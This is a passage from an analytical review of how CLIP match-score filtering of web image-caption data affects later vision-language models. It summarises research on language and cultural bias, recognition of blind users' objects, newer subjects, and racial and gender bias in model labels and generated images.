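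The ratings came from three sources, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found from the public records:

| Source of ratings | Images | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Users of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

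The 50 most active people supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the Simulacra set of AI-generated images. Most images in that set and in LAION-Logos had only one rating. The DPChallenge photographs had about 210 ratings each, but the raters were not globally representative. Of the site's 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and Buschek and Thorp found that 95% of those 41 were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

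DPChallenge users rated photographs as entries in themed contests, and contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. The predictor uses those ratings as if they were general judgements of beauty, so it may give lower scores to pictures with disturbing subjects, however good they are.

### Audits of the predictor

Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the 6.5+ subset with those of all images that scored at least 4.5. For each word they calculated

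PMI = log [ P(kept | word) / P(kept) ]

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's pass rate to the average pass rate. Zero means that captions with the word pass at the average rate, and a negative score means that they pass less often. "Woman" and "women" had the highest score of the identity words tested, and words for men and LGBTQ+ people scored lower. Words for Latino people scored −0.95, so captions with them passed at about 40% of the average rate if the logarithm is natural, or about 50% if it is base 2. Only 26 captions in the 6.5+ subset contained those words, compared with 15,706 that mentioned women.

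The predictor therefore increased the share of captions mentioning women, whereas OpenAI's safety filters reduced it. Taylor and colleagues connect this with the "male gaze", the tendency of Western art to show women for the pleasure of male viewers. This is plausible given who the raters were, but caption counts do not show how the pictures portray women. Stable Diffusion's first version was trained on images that scored at least 5, so a comparison at a threshold of 6.5 may overstate the skew in its data.

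To examine cultural bias, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5. The results for six departments suggest that more than one kind of bias was involved:

| Department | Median score | Works scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 of 37,709 |
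| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues describe a preference for Western and Japanese art, but European sculpture scored about the same as African, American and Oceanian art, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest. Much of the difference is probably due to the predictor scoring flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. The filter will still remove a larger share of the art of cultures that mainly produce carvings, textiles or pottery. Among paintings, the predictor favoured realism. In a separate collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso.

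None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a person's appearance, since pictures of different people also differ in lighting, setting and style. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, edited only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces, making it lighter or darker in steps. On average, the predictor scored both the lighter and the darker versions lower than the originals. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the drop seemed to come more from the editing than from any skin tone.

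On 54 AI-generated faces, by contrast, the predictor appeared to prefer darker skin, and choosing the best-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone by about one level on a standard six-level scale. On real photographs, the same procedure produced no measurable shift. Xu's test shows that editing alone can affect a score, so a test that replaced the woman at the pottery stall with a man should compare two edited pictures, not an edited picture with the original. Xu's test does not rule out racial bias, because changing skin lightness leaves a person's hair and features the same.

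## What models trained on filtered captions fail to recognise

Premise 4 is that later models are worse at recognising the things a filter removed. The best evidence is that models trained mostly on English captions are worse at recognising landmarks and everyday objects from much of the world. The evidence is weaker for equipment that blind people use and for subjects newer than the filter model. Researchers have shown that models handle both badly, but not that filtering is the reason.

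### Training with and without other languages

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested what a model loses when its builders keep only pairs with English captions. They worked at Google DeepMind with SigLIP, a Google model that matches images with text much as CLIP does. Their pairs came from WebLI, Google's own collection of web images and alt text, with little filtering beyond the removal of sensitive and personal material. They made three versions of the data:

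- pairs with English captions only
- pairs in all languages
- pairs in all languages, with the other captions machine-translated into English

Three models were trained on each version, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The translated version is useful because most of the tests use English labels, and a model that learned what a ferry looks like from Turkish captions might still fail to match a picture of one to the word "ferry".

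Four of the tests use pictures from around the world. One covers 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Dollar Street shows household items from homes in 63 countries, GeoDE shows common objects from six regions, and MaRVL shows concepts chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated | Translated minus English only |
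|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
| Common objects (GeoDE) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |
| Finding an image's caption (MS-COCO) | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | −5.28 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The English-only models also tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they took the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

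Dollar Street records each household's monthly income. The English-only models correctly classified 62.4% of the pictures from the richest group and 29.9% of those from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. The English filter therefore widened the gap, but most of it remained without the filter.

Pouget and colleagues tested whether the English-only models lacked only foreign names or had learned less about the pictures themselves. They trained a simple classifier on each model's image vectors to guess which country a picture came from, using up to 25 example pictures per country. On GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with vectors from the English-only models and 36.5% of the time with vectors from models trained on translated global data. The models process no captions or labels in this test, so the English-only models' image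 vectors must contain less information about place.

The experiment did not include a random subset of the global data the same size as the English part, so some of the loss could come from having fewer different pictures. But the English-only models did better on ImageNet and MS-COCO, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### From a language filter to a match-score filter

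These results matter for match-score filtering because OpenAI's CLIP passes English captions at more than twice the rate of captions in other languages. Pouget and colleagues consider the usual way of training on LAION or DataComp an indirect form of English filtering. However, their experiment used a language filter that removed every non-English caption, while CLIP lets some through. The loss from CLIP's bias toward English should therefore be smaller.

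Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after a match-score filter had removed about 60% of the pairs. The filter model had trained on global data, so it should have been fairer to other languages than CLIP is. The model trained on translated global data again scored higher than the one trained on English-only data on landmarks (by 2.46 points) and household objects (by 2.23), about the same on GeoDE, and slightly lower on ImageNet (by 0.64). These numbers are less certain because they trained only one model on each version. Both models were trained on filtered data, so the comparison cannot show how much the filter itself reduced accuracy.

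In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the match score's language bias. They took 128 million pairs from CommonPool, about a third of which had English captions, and machine-translated every caption into English. They then scored each image against both its original caption and the translation, using a public version of Fang and colleagues' filter model. English pairs dominated the top scores for original captions, but pairs originally in other languages made up most of the top scores for translations. The two top-scoring sets shared only about two-thirds of their images.

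Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP-type models on the different selections with the same code and computing budget. They tuned the threshold for each selection, and the GeoDE column gives accuracy in the region where the model did worst:

| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from English captions only | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Selected by original caption | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
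| Selected by original caption, then translated | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Selected by translated caption | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Selections by original and translated caption, combined | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating captions before filtering improved the model, but translating only the captions of images the filter had already chosen made it worse, probably because machine translation garbles many web captions. The benefit must therefore come from the different images the filter chose once every caption was in English. This is the best evidence that a match-score filter's language bias can weaken a later model, because the pool, the filter model and the training budget were the same. Nguyen and colleagues also found that translating before filtering helped when they used OpenAI's CLIP as the filter.

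Selecting images by their translated captions added subjects that English captions rarely cover, such as the *kiji*, Japan's national bird, and the *yalı*, a Turkish waterside house. Nguyen and colleagues note that familiar objects, such as stoves, can look different too. A simple classifier given only the images correctly predicted whether an image had an English caption 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

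When the researchers kept the top 30% of pairs from each ranking, selecting by translated caption raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for pictures from Africa, the largest gain of any region. The gain for Africa is hard to explain because African languages made up only a small part of the data, and translation added more pairs from European languages than from African ones. Some of the added French or Portuguese captions may have belonged to pictures taken in Africa, but the study did not trace where the useful images came from.

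Global data improved ImageNet accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' study but reduced it in Pouget and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two teams had different amounts of data. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only selection had just 16 million pairs, which the model went through about eight times, so new material could help considerably. Pouget and colleagues, at Google, had a far larger collection, and in their main experiment they did not filter out badly matched pairs.

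### How the choice of test hides the loss

A filter that discards pictures from outside the United States and Great Britain can look like an improvement, because builders choose filters and set thresholds largely by how well the resulting models do on tests like ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that 53% of ImageNet's images come from those two countries. Someone who compared Pouget and colleagues' models only on ImageNet and MS-COCO would choose the English-only version and miss that it was worse at recognising landmarks.

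Adding a few global tests to a long list has little effect on the average score. DataComp's 38 tests include GeoDE and Dollar Street, but a gain of 4.2 points on one test raises the average by only about 0.1 points. To notice such a change, a builder would have to look at the global tests separately, preferably by region.

A test can also cover many languages without covering many ways of life. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures from each of 36 language areas, with captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of model when they used its English captions or English translations of the others. They looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Twelve of the 100 pictures from the Arab world were of cars.

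As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues propose training a model on global data first and finishing with a short period on English pairs alone. When English-only data made up the last sixth of training, the model scored 70.33% on ImageNet, within a tenth of a point of the English-only models. It scored 45.91% on landmarks, against 43.84% for the English-only models and 49.46% for those trained only on translated global data. This avoids any loss on ImageNet, as they say, but keeps only about two of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks.

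Mixing equal parts of English-only and translated global data throughout training kept more of the gain, with scores of 48.31% on landmarks and 69.67% on ImageNet. That requires training a new model, whereas a builder who already has a globally trained model can add a period of English-only training with little extra training. Training on English first and global data last improved the landmark score but lowered the ImageNet score by about two points.

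### Equipment that blind people use

CLIP also has trouble with the things that blind people own and photograph. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, which differed in size and training data, on pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken with their phones. On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ordinary web photographs, with gaps ranging from 6.7 to 22.8 points.

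The researchers then compared CLIP's accuracy on different objects within ORBIT, a collection of videos in which 67 blind and low-vision people filmed their belongings. In each trial, CLIP chose an object's name from a list of 20. When the object appeared alone, CLIP was right 58.9% of the time for ordinary things such as keys and 36.5% for things that only blind and low-vision people use, such as guide canes and Braille displays. When other items were in view, the figures were 50.9% and 22.6%.

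Massiceti and colleagues suspected that captions seldom name disability objects, so they searched those in LAION-400M, DataComp-1B and the English part of LAION-5B for the names of ORBIT's objects. After adjusting for the number of search terms, they found that disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones.

That ratio probably understates how rare the specialised equipment is, because about 95% of the matches for disability objects were for glasses, and the search terms for glasses included "glass" and "frame". In DataComp-1B, the terms for guide canes had 50 matches and those for Braille readers had six. These exact counts may be unreliable. "Car" and "vehicle" together had only 57,283 matches in the same dataset, while "man" appeared about 8.5 million times, so the researchers may have counted distinct phrases rather than every mention.

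The researchers also gave CLIP five example pictures of each object instead of its name, and the results were further evidence that names are the problem. For objects shown alone, accuracy rose to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for ordinary ones, and the gap shrank from 17.1 points to 2.1. CLIP's image network could evidently tell the objects apart, but the model had not learned what most of them were called. In cluttered scenes, a gap of 14.6 points remained.

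None of this shows that a filter removed the missing captions, because Massiceti and colleagues counted words only in filtered datasets. Guide canes may be rare on the web, or sellers may have little reason to mention them in alt text.

But the 25 versions of CLIP included three pairs of models that make a more direct comparison possible. In each pair, one model had trained on a sample of CommonPool without a match-score filter and the other on the part of that sample that a CLIP filter kept. The study's appendix estimates how much less likely each model was to recognise an object that only blind and low-vision people use, with flaws in the photograph held constant:

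| Pairs in the sample before filtering | Penalty without the filter | Penalty with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 12.4 points | 20.4 points |
| 128 million | 41.5 points | 57.6 points |
| 1.28 billion | 35.2 points | 31.9 points |

Filtering was associated with a larger penalty in the two smaller samples and a slightly smaller one in the largest, which is the closest in size to the datasets that builders use. The penalty is also measured relative to ordinary objects, so it could grow because filtering helped a model recognise keys and cups, even if its recognition of guide canes stayed the same. These results do not consistently support premise 4 for this kind of object.

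The weakness carries over to models built on CLIP. Massiceti and colleagues tested three of them on the 20 objects that CLIP had recognised best and worst. OWL-ViT, which locates objects in a picture, found six of the ten ordinary objects in every test image, but only three of the ten disability objects in every image. CLIPSeg, which marks an object's outline, was about half as confident about disability objects. DALL-E 2 drew the right object in 74 of 80 attempts for ordinary objects and 18 of 80 for disability objects. It tended to draw a walking stick when asked for a guide cane, and it drew books or rivers when asked for a "Victor Reader Stream", which is a talking-book player.

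The sample is small, but the difference for DALL-E 2 is too large to be chance. However, it isn't an effect of filtering, because all three models use CLIP as a component and can pick up CLIP's gaps in recognition directly, whatever training data their builders chose.

### Missing captions and poor photographs

Blind photographers cannot easily check whether a picture is sharp or the object is in view, so poor photographs may also contribute to CLIP's low accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues separated the effect of photo quality from the effect of the objects. In ORBIT's videos, bad lighting reduced accuracy by 23 points on average and blur by 11. Most flaws reduced accuracy no more for disability objects than for ordinary ones. With the flaws held constant, accuracy was still 29 points lower for objects that only blind and low-vision people use, so rare names and poor photographs seem to be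 largely separate problems.

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, isolated the effect of photograph quality by using products that models should know well. They collected 1,859 photographs taken by blind people of packaged goods, mostly American, and included only products that sighted people could identify from the photograph. Four models described each picture, and a description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety.

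| Model | Clear photographs | Flawed photographs | Photographs with several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

When a photograph of a pack of Sprite Zero left out part of the brand name, three of the models called it Pepsi and one called it Dr Pepper. Such mistakes can be dangerous. One respondent to the study's survey reported that an AI tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic.

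The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But missing captions cannot explain the drop, since the models recognised most or nearly all of the products in clear photographs. Garg and colleagues also conclude that the models did not lack knowledge of the products. They suspect that the training data contained too few blurred pictures, and suggest deliberately blurring or cropping clear photographs for training.

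A match-score filter could contribute to the shortage of blurred pictures. Filtering with CLIP favours stock photographs, which are usually sharp and well framed. If CLIP also gives blurred pictures lower scores, filtering would leave even fewer of them. Testing this would require counting blurred pictures before and after filtering, which neither study of blind people's photographs did.

### Subjects newer than the filter model

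A filter model can't learn about things that first appeared after its training data was collected. OpenAI trained CLIP on data up to 2020, but dataset builders used it to filter web pages from 2021 and 2022. CLIP had little chance to learn what a home COVID-19 test looked like, so it might give a low score to an accurate caption for a photo of one.

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) measured how well older models handle newer material. They worked out when each of CommonPool's image-caption pairs first appeared in Common Crawl, then tested whether models could match the images to their captions in samples from different years. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 8% in accuracy compared with models trained on more recent data. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19.

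Standard tests also hid this weakness. On variants of ImageNet, OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones. Even on recent pictures of ImageNet's categories, they lost only about 1% on average, though they lost about 4% on motor vehicles. Most of those categories change slowly, but recent pictures for "mask" showed surgical masks instead of fancy-dress masks.

*TiC-CLIP* reports preliminary evidence that DataComp's best filtering method, which relies on OpenAI's CLIP, skews the selected image-caption pairs towards earlier years. Models trained on data filtered this way could be slower to learn about new things.

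However, the newer models in the comparison included some trained on LAION-5B and DataComp, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. Those models kept their accuracy on pairs from 2021 and 2022, so CLIP had let through enough recent material for them to outperform it. COVID-19 may be an easy case, because the web had so many pictures of masks and tests that a filter could remove most of them and still leave plenty. A new medical device or a local festival appears in far fewer pictures, so the same filtering might leave too few to learn from.

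## How models trained on filtered captions portray and judge people

Premise 5 is that successor models also portray people differently. It concerns value-relevant behaviour, meaning outputs that carry a judgement about people or about what matters, such as whom a model draws as a chief executive or labels a criminal. A model that matches a stranger's face with "criminal" makes a judgement that nothing in the photograph supports, whereas one that fails to recognise a guide cane lacks knowledge.

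Researchers look for such judgements in three places:

- associations inside the model, such as whether its vectors for Black people's faces lie closer to unpleasant words than its vectors for white people's faces do
- labels that the model gives to pictures of people
- pictures or text that the model produces

Training data clearly influences a model's associations and the images it generates. But almost every study compares datasets that differ in more than their filter, so there is only weak evidence that match-score filtering itself changes how models portray or judge people.

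### Association tests

Association tests adapt a method from psychology, in which people sort words and pictures and psychologists infer from their speed what they associate. For a model, researchers compare cosine similarities instead. A test needs two groups of things, X and Y, such as pictures of flowers and of insects, and two sets of attributes, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each picture w gets a score

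s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two flower pictures score 0.06 and 0.04, and two insect pictures score 0.00 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.06 and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.032, so d is about 1.9. Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, d reflects how cleanly the two groups separate, and a large d can come from small differences in similarity.

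Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. The tests compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, women with men, European Americans with African Americans, and young people with old people. A positive d means the model associates the first group in each pair more strongly with pleasant things, as people tend to. On average, d was 1.34 for flowers, 1.49 for instruments, 0.36 for women, 0.25 for European Americans and 0.01 for the young. The race and age results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.55 for race and 0.74 for age.

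Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to find out which features of a model predicted its scores:

d = β₀ + β₁ log(model size) + β₂ (architecture) + β₃ (dataset family) + β₄ log(dataset size) + adjustments for the kind of test + error

The coefficient β₃ estimates how much higher d is for one family of datasets than for CC12M, the reference dataset of 12 million pairs.

| Dataset family | How the builders chose the pairs | Coefficient | 95% interval |
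|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | A network trained to filter data | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | Raw pool, possibly with some filtered subsets | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| DataComp | CLIP match score and other filters | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | Text search | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | CLIP match score | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | Balancing captions across a list of terms | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

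Model size and architecture made little difference to bias. Ghate and colleagues conclude that dataset choice is the most important predictor of bias, and that models trained on data filtered to improve performance tend to be more biased.

The second conclusion is much less secure. CC12M's builders replaced people's names with a "person" marker, and several of the tests use names to represent race, gender or age. Almost any ordinary web dataset might therefore look biased next to CC12M, even if no one had filtered it by match score. OpenAI's data, collected by text search, has a slightly higher coefficient than LAION's.

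CommonPool and DataComp offer the most relevant comparison, because DataComp's builders selected their data from CommonPool. The coefficients are close, but CommonPool's is slightly higher, the opposite of what the conclusion about filters implies. Even this comparison may not fully separate filtered from unfiltered data. Some public CommonPool models were trained on a whole sample and others only on the part a CLIP filter kept, and Ghate and colleagues do not list which ones they grouped together.

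DFN does stand out, although its interval overlaps all the others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but these intervals are probably too narrow because the regression treats each model's 26 results as independent observations.

It is also unclear how much of DFN's coefficient concerns people. Eight of the 26 tests are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and models that performed better on standard benchmarks tended to have larger effects on these tests (correlations of 0.56 for flowers and 0.78 for instruments). DFN produces unusually accurate models, so part of its coefficient may come from their having learned that people like flowers. In addition, the regression counts any rise in d as more bias, even a move from −0.5 to 0 on an age test, which would make a model neutral. A separate analysis of the race, gender and age tests, using each score's distance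 from zero, would show more about the effect of filtering.

DFN also did well on a different test of bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) had 194 models judge whether celebrities in photographs had blonde hair. Few of the men are blond, so a model that uses gender as a shortcut will misjudge many of those who are. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups (blonde or not, male or female) and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group. Models trained on DFN's larger dataset averaged 86.2% on this measure, the highest of any dataset.

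These findings are compatible because a model can classify a blond man's hair color correctly and still place his face close to unpleasant words. The hair test rewards accurate vision, and ImageNet accuracy predicted its results fairly well (a correlation of 0.68). A builder who used only this test would conclude that filtering reduces bias, though the association tests alone might support the opposite conclusion.

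Results can also change with the choice of pictures. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) measured gender bias in 29 CLIP-type models, first on a whole collection of photographs and then on groups of similar ones. The model that ranked fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures containing guitars.

### Who gets labelled a criminal

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested how the labels models give to people change as the training dataset grows. It compared models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on the English part of LAION-5B, which has more than five times as many image-caption pairs. The test used 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. Each model matched every portrait with one of eight labels: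 "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

The table gives the share of men whom three designs labelled "criminal":

| Model design | Black men, smaller dataset | Black men, larger dataset | White men, smaller dataset | White men, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
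| ViT-L/14 (the largest) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

The larger dataset made the label more common in the largest model and less common in the other two. The gap between Black and white men grew from 10 points to 46 in ViT-B/32, even though both groups received the label less often, and narrowed slightly in ViT-B/16.

Most of the increase for Black men in the largest model came from one insulting label replacing another, as "criminal" rose by about 63 points and "suspicious person" fell by about 65. The change for white women was arguably worse, because "human being" fell by about 56 points and the two crime labels together rose by about the same amount. "Human being" also fell by about 41 points for Latina women, but it rose by 50 for Asian men.

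LAION also lowered its match-score threshold for the larger dataset, so the amount of data and the strictness of the filter changed together. Birhane and colleagues say that batch size and the number of passes through the data, which they could not control, probably affected the results too. They also warn that the models are so brittle that a different set of labels could reverse the findings. The wording of the labels probably matters here, since web captions rarely call anyone "a human being". The study is good evidence that these models make degrading matches under a standard test, but it can't show whether the filter made those matches more or less likely.

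Comparisons with OpenAI's CLIP are no clearer. OpenAI did not select its training data by match score, so a consistent difference between its models and those trained on LAION might be evidence of the filter's effect. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared the two families of models and identified the source of the data as the main influence on social bias, with stronger gender and racial skews in the models trained on LAION. But in their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-400M gave people offensive labels slightly less often than OpenAI's did. OpenAI's and LAION's datasets also drew on different web pages, so neither result isolates the filter's effect.

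Successors clearly did not copy the filter model's tendency to give people non-human labels. OpenAI's CLIP had attached such labels to about 14% of Black people's faces. Gadre and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on their best models, some of which were trained on CLIP-filtered data, and the highest score for a non-human label in any group was 0.1%. Birhane and colleagues also found almost no non-human labels in the models trained on LAION. If few of the pairs that the filter kept link people with apes, a successor has little chance to learn the association.

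Gadre and colleagues' filtered models also misclassified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men in the FairFace photographs as female. The blurred faces in the training images may have contributed to these errors. Gadre and colleagues advise against using these models for any decision about people.

The size of a dataset may matter more for subtler judgements. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested whether 43 CLIP models form the snap impressions that people form from faces. It found that the models' impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness, matched people's only in models trained on the largest dataset. The models were also more likely to reproduce an impression if it was widely shared in society. Keeping more of the web in a dataset may therefore teach a model more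 of the web's prejudices as well as more knowledge.

### From captions to generated pictures

Image generators produce familiar stereotypes. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Imagen for a manager talking to a secretary, and in their examples the managers were men and the secretaries were women. Imagen's training data included LAION-400M, so that dataset's captions are an obvious place to look for an explanation.

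In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in nearly the whole dataset. Detection software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, in 107.5 million images. Three AI models then labelled a sample, and the researchers used the cases where the models agreed to train classifiers for perceived gender and race. The gender labels were reliable. In a check of 648 images, people never labelled someone female when the classifier had labelled them male, or the reverse. The race labels agreed only moderately with people's judgements, but two people agreed with each other only slightly better.

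About 42% of the detected people were men and 35% were women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those pictures with the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in share among captions with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
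| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture may be a police officer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal. CLIP's training does not distinguish between them, so a model trained on these pairs can learn to link Black and Middle Eastern men with crime even if every caption is accurate.

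Girrbach and colleagues used lists of words for jobs, roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", to measure how closely models follow the data. For each word, they took the captions that contained it and whose pictures showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test pictures, so a straight line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words.

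They also generated 742,000 pictures with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". The share of women in the pictures followed the share in LAION-400M about as closely as CLIP's associations did, and a linear fit explained 63% to 64% of the variation. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

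These percentages are easy to misread because a straight line can fit well even when the generator exaggerates the imbalances in its data. Suppose women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers in a dataset, and a generator draws only female nurses and only male engineers. A straight line fits these two points perfectly. A good fit shows only that words with more women in the data tend to get more women in the pictures. Stable Diffusion could also pick up associations directly from the CLIP model it uses as a component, so the data may not be the only cause of the imbalances in its pictures.

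The study covers only filtered data, but Hong and colleagues' audit allows a rough estimate of the filter's effect. In that audit, male-labelled faces passed the filter at about 1.15 times the rate of female-labelled ones. If women made up 30% of the doctors pictured in the raw pool and the same ratio applied to them, their share would fall to about 27% after filtering. A generator that reproduced the data exactly would then draw about three fewer women in every hundred doctors. The filter would therefore add to the imbalance, but by much less than the imbalance already in the raw pool.

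The effect could be larger for some jobs, because CLIP's scores also favour stereotypes. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports a test of CLIPScore, the caption measure based on the match score, on pictures of medical workers. For the word "doctor", men scored 0.02 higher than women on average. For "nurse", they scored 0.061 lower. If the researchers used the standard version of CLIPScore, the difference for "doctor" is about 0.008 in match score. Since 16% of LAION-5B's pairs score within 0.01 of the cutoff, a disadvantage of that size could remove around 13% of the female doctors who would otherwise have passed. (Real captions usually contain more than a job title, so the true loss could be smaller.)

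The same skew can affect how developers evaluate image generators, since CLIPScore is a common measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. In the *Bias Begets Bias* test, a model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than one that drew equal numbers of men and women. A developer who picked the model with the better score would choose the more stereotyped one, whatever data it had trained on.

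### Whether CLIP's biases reach systems built on it

Many systems use a CLIP model as a component, and researchers disagree about whether those systems inherit its biases. This differs from bias spreading through filtering, but it matters for premise 5 because a successor model's bias does less harm if it disappears in products built on that model.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found that models' biased associations between images and words carried over strongly into their search results. They tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and a related model, BLIP-2, on image and text search. In one experiment, they first measured how closely a model matched each of 1,000 portraits of Black women to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words for each portrait from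 a list of about 20,000, and used human ratings to calculate how pleasant those words were. When a portrait matched the negative words more closely in the first step, the model also tended to retrieve more negative words for it in the second. Across 114 such analyses, covering six groups of people, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

A high correlation is unsurprising here because both measurements use the same vectors. Ghate and colleagues reply that the result isn't trivial, since the correlations varied between groups and some were as low as about 0.5. Their study does show that association scores predict practical outcomes. In these models, Black women's and Black men's faces had the most negative associations, and a search engine that used the vectors unchanged would reproduce those associations.

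Ramos and colleagues tested whether more biased CLIP-type models produce more biased systems after further training. They chose ten such models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, which translated image vectors into a form the language model could use. The resulting systems answered questions about images and wrote captions. Ramos and colleagues then calculated 28 correlations between the bias of the original models and that of the resulting systems, using several measures related to gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

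Their explanation is that the language model acts as a common target. Because the language model's weights were frozen, training pushed the outputs of all the connecting networks towards the same form, and the differences between the original CLIP models shrank. The average similarity between the models' representations of a set of images rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 afterwards.

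This is a plausible reason why the choice of CLIP model made little difference. However, with only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. All ten CLIP models were also trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. If that filter gave them all the same bias, comparing them with each other could not detect it.

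The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ghate and colleagues compared portraits within a model and used its vectors unchanged. Ramos and colleagues compared different models, after training had changed how later parts of the system used the vectors. They also cite earlier research in which a vision model's original bias affected its later behaviour only if the new training data was scarce or also biased. A developer who uses CLIP for search can expect to get its biases too, but if the developer connects CLIP to a language model and trains the result on plenty of other data, the new data may matter more.

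### The missing experiment

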